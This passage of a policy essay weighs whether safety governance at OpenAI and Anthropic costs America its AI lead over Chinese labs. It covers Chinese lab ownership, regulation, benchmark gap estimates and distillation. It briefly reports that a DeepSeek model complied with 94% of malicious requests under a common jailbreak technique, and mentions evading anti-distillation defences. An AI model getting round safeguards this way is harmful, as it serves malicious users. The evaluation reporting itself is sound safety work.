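The critics have interests of their own. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where Lu works as a resident journalist. Hashim edits Transformer, so the publication was covering its own editor's research. But the foundation also once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two research organisations, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that helped shape Biden's policy of containing China. Because it has funded people on both sides, its funding is a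 poor guide to what any of them will conclude.

### What happened to a 2023 forecast

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that America would not lose its lead by regulating AI. They thought Chinese language models were well behind American ones and relied heavily on American research and chips, and that censorship held back Chinese developers.

Toner worked at CSET and sat on OpenAI's board. That November she voted to dismiss Altman, and she left the board when he returned. Xiao was a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and Ding was an academic. Toner's and Xiao's ties might have inclined them toward opposite views on regulation.

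The two countries' resources supported this optimism. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a comparison of national AI industries, counted 61 notable American machine learning models in 2023 and 15 Chinese ones. American private investment in AI that year was $67.22 billion, almost nine times the Chinese total.

The United States still leads, as Toner and her co-authors expected, but by months, and Chinese developers have caught up faster than the essay suggested they would, with far less money. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend $650 billion in that year alone. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how chip restrictions raised Chinese developers'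 costs and how they responded by building models that needed less computing power. Toner and her co-authors were right that China would be short of chips, but the shortage held its models back less than they had hoped.

Their claim about regulation is harder to judge. Congress passed no general law on frontier models in the two years after the essay, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The American lead shrank under light regulation, so heavy regulation cannot have been the cause. But any delay from regulation would matter more now that the lead is shorter.

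### Sincere advocates

Many people who warned about China had no commercial reason to do so. Jason Matheny, who helped develop export controls under Biden, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) found that government officials and policy commentators were largely responsible for talk of an AI cold war, because they considered AI's military uses vital to national security. If so, companies took advantage of a fear that others had their own good reasons to spread.

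Politicians of both parties share that fear. Abiri quotes senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, each calling for America to beat China. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, repeated the description of DeepSeek's R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment" after it appeared. Lu also accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

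Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly after publishing it, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion. He published his views before he made the money, which suggests that he meant them. But someone planning such a fund would also have good reason to publish its investment case first.

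An argument can be sound even when the people making it benefit from it, just as a company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of a real danger. Competition with China is also easier to demonstrate now than when Altman described a secret project in 2017, because anyone can download the Chinese models and test them. Rosen (2026), in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, thinks the race is intensifying and could determine the future of innovation worldwide. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real but thinks Washington is wrong to build its strategy on a single decisive race to AGI.

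### What motive can show about the five premises

A speaker's motive for making a claim weakens their statement as evidence, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. Suppose you think there is a 40 per cent chance that a lab's safety committee is delaying its progress by months, and the lab then says that it is. If the lab would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, your estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If the lab would say so whether or not it was true, your estimate should stay at 40 per cent.

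The labs' motives therefore matter most where outsiders have to rely on what the labs tell them. This is largely true of premise 3, that internal checks slow labs down, reduce their capital or make them less reliable, because few outsiders can see how a committee affects research. A lab that makes this claim should be able to say when the delays happened or which investors it lost.

Outsiders can check more of premises 2 and 4 for themselves. They can measure the American lead by testing public models, and they can read the rules China imposes on its developers, so it hardly matters who benefits from the answers. Unreleased models are an exception, since only the labs and perhaps their governments know how good they are.

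The companies' motives have no direct bearing on premise 1, that it matters greatly who leads. But they are a reason not to count the premise's supporters as if each had reached that view independently. If a company funds a campaign group, their views are closer to one opinion than to two.

The critics' evidence is most useful against premise 5, that loosening the checks would be acceptably safe. The labs would gain from looser checks, while the public would bear much of the risk. If executives will exaggerate a foreign threat to get money or avoid a law, directors or trustees who can question them without risking their own jobs are also more valuable.

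The critics' examples concern subsidies, antitrust, regulation and chips. None shows a lab citing China to escape oversight by its own charity, trust or safety committee, and OpenAI left China out of its case for restructuring in 2025. The record is good reason for suspicion if a lab does make that argument, but it doesn't show that any lab already has.

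## Whether Chinese developers work under fewer constraints

As far as the public record shows, no leading Chinese AI company has a charity, trust or safety committee that can stop a release. In that sense Chinese developers are freer than OpenAI and Anthropic. But premise 4 of the rivalry argument, that Chinese rivals bear no equal burden, covers any constraint that takes up their time or capital. The Chinese government imposes several such constraints, and it also helps some developers much more than others.

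### Who owns the Chinese labs

People who call a Chinese lab "state-backed" may mean that the state owns shares in it, subsidises its computing, buys its products or tells it what to build. Many backers of Chinese labs are private.

Liang Wenfeng, who had made a fortune running the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that the company closed its first external funding round in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang contributed around 20 billion yuan.

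Most of the state money arrived in the second round that autumn, when DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* disclosed the investors. According to a summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most, about 9.6% each, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

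These investors have little formal power. They put their money into a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and they have no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). If state investors own 27% of that partnership, their share of DeepSeek from this round is less than 5%. In the first round, the national AI fund was the only outside investor allowed to keep its votes. It paid about 980 million yuan for roughly 0.25% of the company.

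The other three labs have different backers:

- **Moonshot**, which makes the Kimi models, is a private start-up worth about $30 billion in June 2026. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought roughly 36% of the company.
- **Alibaba** develops its Qwen models inside a company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. It pays for them largely from its shopping and cloud businesses. A partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors.
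- **Zhipu** grew out of Tsinghua University and has sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. Investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought stakes before the listing, and its customers include public bodies. Of the four, it best fits the description "state-backed".

Local governments also subsidise computing. Some give companies vouchers for it, and some cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. Many companies are eligible, and it is hard to tell how much any one lab has received.

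### Was OpenAI right about DeepSeek?

In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled. The submission, which Transformer quotes, contrasted American AI with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". DeepSeek had no outside shareholders at the time, so the state could not have controlled it through ownership. OpenAI did not identify a subsidy.

The evidence for looser control is better. Liang attended meetings with Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping in early 2025. That June, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, though the official offered little public proof. Chinese law also requires companies to assist intelligence work when asked. The government can therefore compel DeepSeek to act, as it can any company in China, but this doesn't mean it runs the company.

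State-owned companies have invested about 28 billion yuan in DeepSeek since OpenAI described it, so the description fits somewhat better now. But the companies bought shares with that money, so it was a subsidy only if they overpaid, and Liang still makes the decisions.

### What the constraints slow down

| Constraint | What it involves | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
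| Registration and security review | Tests before a company offers an AI service to the Chinese public | Little | Up to several months, at least for a first service |
| Content rules | No answers that challenge the Communist Party's rule | Some extra filtering of data and tuning | More testing |
| Labelling | Visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content, since September 2025 | None | Very little |
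| Party organisations | Companies must allow party members to organise at work | None known | None known |
| Special state shares | A stake of about 1%, often with a board seat | None known | Possible, mainly over content |
| Limits on travel and foreign deals | Official approval for some trips; power to undo sales to foreigners | Indirect, through hiring and capital | None known |
| Scarce chips | American export controls and Chinese pressure to use domestic chips | Large | Less capacity to serve customers |

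The registration rules, which date from August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that are only doing research, so a lab can train a model without waiting for approval. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.

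An employee of one Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first review for reasons officials did not make clear, then passed on the second attempt after a process lasting months. Silicon Valley companies would strongly object to a safety committee that held back a model for that long. But Chinese labs now release new models every few weeks or months, so the review cannot take that long every time. It is probably most burdensome for a company launching its first service.

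Officials can also intervene after a launch. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

### Chips

The chip shortage slows training more than any other constraint. While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan. That was more than five times the price in most countries, and it was one reason DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target, 凤凰网 reports. If the state were giving DeepSeek all the computing power it needed, the price would have mattered less to the company.

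The United States caused much of this shortage, so not all of it is a burden of Chinese governance, but Beijing has added to it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on them, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia, which delayed the model beyond its planned launch in May. The government's industrial policy clearly slowed research at a leading Chinese lab, in a way that a committee reviewing finished models does not.

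The policy may still benefit China. If Huawei's chips improve because Chinese labs have to use them, the labs will eventually depend less on American suppliers. A supporter of the rivalry argument could therefore see the delay as helping Chinese labs in the long run, whereas a delay by a safety committee does not give an American lab better chips.

### Staff, foreign buyers and special shares

Since early 2026 some leading AI specialists at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel abroad. Bloomberg reported in September that the government had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives. A Taiwanese summary, Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), adds that the policy is not a complete travel ban and may not cover every restricted employee's family.

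Under separate rules that took effect on 15 September, citizens who break China's controls on importing and exporting technology may be unable to leave the country. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that security offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

Chinese founders also have less freedom to sell their companies. Meta paid about $2 billion for Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, and in April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. InternetUA reports that the government then moved to limit American investment in companies working on sensitive technology.

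None of this stops a training run, and keeping engineers in China may even help Chinese labs in the short term. It is likely to hurt them later, because ambitious engineers who expect to lose their freedom to travel have a reason to emigrate before anyone considers them important.

The special state shares are the Chinese arrangement most like an American internal check. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and received a board seat. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. Like the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special share at Anthropic, such a share gives someone other than the executives and ordinary investors a say in the company's decisions. But that person answers to the state, and the share's main known purpose is to supervise content.

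### Political control and safety

Most of the Chinese constraints protect the government's political authority or keep technology in the country, so the Chinese system could delay a harmless model and approve a dangerous one. A reviewer can stop a chatbot's launch because it criticises the Communist Party, even if the model could not hurt anyone. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a model that might help someone build a weapon, including one the US government wants released.

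China's technical standards cover privacy, discrimination and illegal content, and a government framework published in 2025 discusses the possible loss of human control over AI. In Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), an official promises stronger AI regulation between 2026 and 2030. This regulation is still only a promise, but if it required tests for catastrophic risks, Chinese developers would face some of the same delays as a cautious American lab.

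For premise 4, a month spent removing forbidden political answers counts the same as a month spent testing for biological weapons, because both delay a developer equally. The purpose of the constraint matters for premise 5, because the weapons testing gives the public some protection.

### What Chinese labs have promised

Zhipu was the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework describing the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Zhipu missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing its framework, as did several Western signatories.

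In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to form safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their safety work. The commitments gave no outsider the power to stop a release and listed no penalty for breaking them.

DeepSeek has since done some of what it promised. When *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek included safety tests and acknowledged that harmful answers were easier to get from the model without additional filters. The same month, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Although the centre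 has an interest in making American models look good, the gap is very large.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for safety. It acknowledged that it was judging them partly on voluntary disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies because they rely more on regulation. The grades are therefore better evidence of how little the labs publish than of how carefully they work. All these results are more than a year old, and the labs have released many models since.

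The leading Chinese labs appear to take some precautions, but the evidence does not show that anyone in them could insist on a precaution the founder opposed. Supporters of the rivalry argument are right that these labs have no counterpart to OpenAI's safety committee.

### What China is trying to build

Observers disagree about China's aims, which affect how long its political controls are likely to last. Officials will probably keep the controls if they mainly want useful, obedient AI, but might suspend them if they think they are in a race for superintelligence.

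China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to increase growth and cope with an ageing population. Xinhua reports that China has opened more than 30 national bases for testing AI applications, and that planners intend to prioritize uses such as mining, work at heights and disaster response. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), planners also describe the initiative as a way to create new sources of growth.

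China's current Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The Chinese term, which translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", is also less dramatic than the English one. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the Communist Party had long asked what AI could do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials as wanting widespread use that they can monitor and steer.

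Several founders have a more ambitious goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Jiang, Liang told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, and he repeatedly said he was pursuing AGI. The heads of Zhipu and Alibaba have voiced similar ambitions. They do not all mean the same thing by AGI, and some prominent Chinese scientists think it will require a body that can act in the physical world.

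People who think China is not racing can point out that a founder's ambition does not amount to a national programme, and that the state has not centralised the country's computing power. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers in general to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no concrete experience of it. On this reading, the Chinese government has little reason to free its labs from political control.

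On the opposing reading, Chinese companies could reach AGI without an official plan, just as OpenAI began pursuing it without one from Washington. The state has also become more involved. In 2026 state companies invested heavily in the lab whose founder talks most plainly about AGI, and the government began treating leading engineers as strategic assets. In September China and the United States agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

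Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. A telephone company might buy shares in DeepSeek because it expects a profit, and a government that wanted AI only for its factories would still try to keep its best engineers. But one argument for the first reading, that no Chinese lab has enough money to seriously pursue AGI, is out of date. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised about $23 billion in two rounds.

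The public evidence suggests that the Chinese state is not running a crash programme to build AGI, but is allowing, and now helping to finance, DeepSeek's private attempt. The state has also kept its political controls over that attempt, so Chinese labs are unlikely to be free of them soon.

### Who can stop a release

Premise 4 is correct that Chinese labs lack internal safety checks, but wrong if it means that they operate without comparable delays. Registration can delay a first release for months, and official pressure to use Chinese chips has delayed training. Nobody has measured the total delay, so the evidence does not show whether governance slows Chinese or American labs more.

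DeepSeek is structured internally more like Meta than like OpenAI. Its founder can act without asking a trust or committee, but has to satisfy a government with much wider powers over what a model may output.

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in charge | Liang Wenfeng can stop a release for any reason | Sam Altman can stop one for any reason, but the board can overrule him | Mark Zuckerberg can stop one for any reason |
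| Body inside the company that can stop a release against that person's wishes | None publicly known | The Safety and Security Committee, for safety or security reasons | None |
| Body that can replace the directors | Liang controls the votes | The charity's board, to protect the mission; stockholders can remove up to a third in a year | Zuckerberg controls the votes |
| Government | The internet regulator can refuse to register a public service, over political content or security | The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model, as it did with two of Anthropic's | The same export powers apply |

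## Whether the checks have cost American labs their lead

American models are still ahead of Chinese ones. Estimates from 2026 put the lead at three to eight months, depending on what the researchers tested and when. A long delay could use up a lead that short, so premise 2 of the rivalry argument is plausible. Premise 3, that American labs lose time, capital or reliability to internal checks, has much weaker support. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with such checks, are among the leaders and have raised very large sums. But outsiders do not know how much safety reviews have delayed their work.

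### Estimates of the lead

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which companies let people use but not download. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. The first closed model to score as high on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had done so 93 days earlier.

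That figure grows by one each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. The gap is 52 days if counted to that date. The lead between the same two models is therefore less than two months or more than three, depending on the date chosen.

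CAISI (2026), the US government centre that tests AI models, published a longer estimate in May, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. It tested the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

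pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fitted the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and every 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. The eight-month figure comes from comparing DeepSeek's model with GPT-5, an older OpenAI model that performed about as well and had come out eight months earlier.

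In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking and did not estimate the gap with American models in months. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in in none of the 41 tasks, and the best American models achieved it in 20.

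| Source | Date | Models behind the frontier | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, a research group | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, the British institute | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Zhipu | Hacking | 6–7 months |
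| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, but CAISI estimated that the same model was eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% in three mathematics competitions, almost level with GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

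A test can't show which model is ahead if every good model gets a nearly perfect score. Scores on public tests can also be inflated, because developers can tune a model to them or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests should therefore count for more in deciding how much delay the country can accept, because a model has to handle unfamiliar problems to be useful in a conflict.

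Old tests cause a similar problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis compares models era by era. By its scoring, DeepSeek's V3 had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 to 95.5. But OpenAI had already moved on to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

Chinese models also seem to be further behind at hacking than in general ability, which helps explain why Epoch AI's October figure is twice Raschka's. Some of the extra lag in hacking may be deliberate. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights.

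Unreleased models are the largest omission from all these estimates. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), David Sacks said in July that the American lead was even wider if the labs' unreleased models were counted. He may well be right, but Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot compare the two sets.

A safety hold also distorts public rankings of AI models. If a committee keeps a finished model from customers for a month, the rankings will show a shorter American lead during that month, even though the lab's abilities have not changed. Anyone who used the rankings to measure how far the hold set the lab back would overestimate the effect.

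The estimates do not show the American lead steadily shrinking. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The British institute found that the gap in hacking narrowed from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven. Much of the movement comes from the timing of releases. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which is not the measure Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model in October. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

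### What sets the lead

Compute is the clearest American advantage. Alibaba's three-year AI budget is less than a tenth of what the four largest American data-centre companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A lab that short of chips has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

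Labs need capital to buy the chips. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, roughly three times what DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds that year. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the long-term gap between open and closed models mainly to economics, because revenue attracts the investment that pays for better models.

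But spending alone clearly doesn't determine the lead, or Chinese labs would be years behind. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have cared more about making Ergo cheap to run than about getting the highest score.

Talent is part of the explanation but is much harder to measure. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to its own inventions, including a new method for adjusting the model during training and a more efficient way to keep track of long texts. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that a developer cannot get such ideas by distillation. This is largely right, because a model's answers reveal little about how its makers designed it.

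Distillation is the most disputed factor. It lets a developer skip some of the expensive trial and error that went into a stronger model. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

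A congressional report in November came closer to the official's view. It found that much of China's "apparent progress" depended on abilities extracted from American models, and that American companies were helping to supply Chinese developers' training data (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The timing of Chinese releases offers a rough test. After Anthropic and other American labs strengthened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, and some observers concluded that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the most direct evidence against that conclusion. The release shows that Chinese progress had not stopped. But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected from American models before the defences were strengthened.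 The defences may also have been easy to evade.

Kimi K3's weakness at hacking also fits a mixed explanation. The Decoder suggested distillation might account for it. A developer using distillation can copy only what the stronger model outputs to customers, and American labs block many requests for help with attacks. If distillation explains much of China's general progress, Chinese labs may find it harder to catch up in the abilities that American labs restrict most.

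If internal checks have shortened the American lead, it is probably by slowing the labs' research or deterring investors or staff. The checks have no obvious effect on China's chip supply or on how easily Chinese developers can copy a model already on sale. The evidence on staff is thin and mixed. Former OpenAI employees have called the charity's control helpful for recruiting, but a researcher who wants new work released quickly might prefer a lab without a safety committee.

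### American labs with and without checks

In late October 2026, American labs without internal checks were not pulling ahead of those with them on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. They should have been if the checks were a serious handicap.

| Lab | Who can overrule the person in charge | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Directors elected by the trust | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
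| Moonshot | No outside body publicly known | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 |
| OpenAI | The charity's board and its safety committee | GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Google | No comparable body publicly known | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 |
| Meta | Nobody | Muse Wonder | Below 55 |

Willison gives all the scores except Meta's. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's model had passed Muse Wonder on the index. Anthropic was still in front on 3 December, when its Claude Fable 5.2 led all the closed models in Raschka's comparison.

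xAI had no model near the top either. On 10 November Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Musk has no trust or safety committee to blame for that. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, and if it does, the comparison will look different.

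When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the largest version was 71 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure. Only Kimi K3.1 Pro has a shorter gap on his list, at 64 days. Two years after Llama 3.1's release, a Chinese start-up had passed Meta. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, so a change in governance cannot explain its decline.

Sacks said in July that the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic was the best indicator of who was leading the world market. Those are the two labs with internal checks, so he unintentionally added to the evidence that the checks have not cost American labs their lead.

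None of this proves that the checks help. The comparison covers only five American companies, even counting xAI, and they differ in age, staff, money and strategy. Google, whose parent company's founders hold a majority of the votes, tied with OpenAI, so labs can do well without a charity or trust. Labs may also keep their checks because they are succeeding, since a lab with eager investors can keep an unusual structure that a struggling one might have to give up.

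The checks have also had few chances to slow the labs down. OpenAI's charity tried to replace its chief executive in 2023 and failed. According to Zinner, Anthropic's trust gained its present right to elect four directors only in February 2026. Nobody has publicly reported that those directors stopped a model. If the checks were used every month, the labs might do much worse.

The comparison is evidence against the claim that a lab with an internal check cannot lead, but it cannot rule out that the check slowed the lab down slightly. Anthropic might have been a few weeks further ahead without its trust, and a ranking of five companies could not show that.

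### Whether the checks deter investors

OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that its structure, in which a charity controlled a business with capped profits, had put off many investors. But it had raised a great deal under that structure, including $13 billion from Microsoft. In March 2025 it announced a $40 billion round, then the largest any private company had raised, although investors made part of it conditional on changes to the structure. The resulting changes removed the cap on profits but left the charity in control.

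Anthropic's offering is a more recent and larger test. Anthropic (2026) reported that it received about $91.6 billion from selling shares to the public in November and about $26 billion from selling non-voting shares to seven technology companies, before fees. It had raised $65 billion privately six months earlier. The public sale was the biggest in history, ahead of the roughly $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX raised in June, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). SpaceX has owned xAI since February and has no trust overseeing it, but it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, which makes its offering harder to compare with Anthropic's.

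Zinner found that $12.5 billion of the purchases by Google and the chip company AMD replaced financing they had already promised, so that part was not new money. Five of the seven companies that bought non-voting shares also sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners, so they had a reason to keep a large customer well funded whatever they thought of its governance.

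The sale also cannot isolate the effect of the trust. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so public investors would have had little control even without the trust, and some may have bought shares because they trusted the founders to protect the business. Still, the sale shows that investors will supply more than $100 billion without getting control of the board, which makes it hard to argue that a trust keeps a successful lab from raising the capital it needs.

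A trust could still lower the price investors pay for a lab's shares. If Anthropic's trust led them to pay 5% less, the company would have lost about $6 billion, roughly what it needs for one month of the commitments falling due in the following year. That would be a real cost, but few people would expect it to decide a contest with China. The same discount would hurt a struggling lab more, because it has to sell a larger part of itself for each billion it raises.

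### What a two-week hold would cost

If a committee held back a model for two weeks, the American lead over China would shrink by 14 days, assuming that all research at the leading American lab stopped during the hold, no other American lab was close behind, and China kept advancing at the same rate. That is about 15% of a three-month lead, roughly Raschka's estimate, and about 7% of a lead of six and a half months, the middle of Epoch AI's range for hacking.

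If the lab's researchers can keep using the new model during the review, delaying its release does not reduce the country's AI capabilities. The lab may lose sales, and lower revenue could eventually leave it with fewer chips, but a two-week delay is unlikely to reduce its chip supply much.

This difference matters more when holds are repeated. Each hold on research puts a lab further behind, whereas repeated holds on release leave each model only two weeks late, because the next model is still ready when it would have been anyway.

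| What happens | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a lead of six and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues during the hold | None | None |
| All research stops for two weeks, once | 15% | 7% |
| All research stops for two weeks, four times in a year | 60% | 28% |

A committee that regularly stopped research could therefore seriously damage a short lead, and supporters of the rivalry argument would be right to worry about it. But the most that OpenAI's committee is known to have done is formally request two delays. Those requests would have used up half of a three-month lead only if each had stopped research for more than three weeks and no other American lab had been able to fill the gap.

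Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If a hold had delayed the release by two weeks, the model would still have come out before Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared on 23 October, and an American model would have stayed at the top of the Intelligence Index. If the hold had lasted until the end of October, Moonshot would have led the index for about a week, unless another American lab had released something better. That would have embarrassed Washington, and Anthropic might have lost some customers, but its researchers would have had Opus 5.5 the whole time.

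### What would settle the question

OpenAI and Anthropic could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing a record of their holds. For each one, outsiders would need to know:

- when the model was ready, and when the hold began and ended;
- whether the hold covered public release, use by the lab's own researchers or further training;
- whether the committee, the trust's directors or the executives ordered it;
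- whether the next model arrived later than the lab had planned;
- whether another American lab had an equally capable model at the time.

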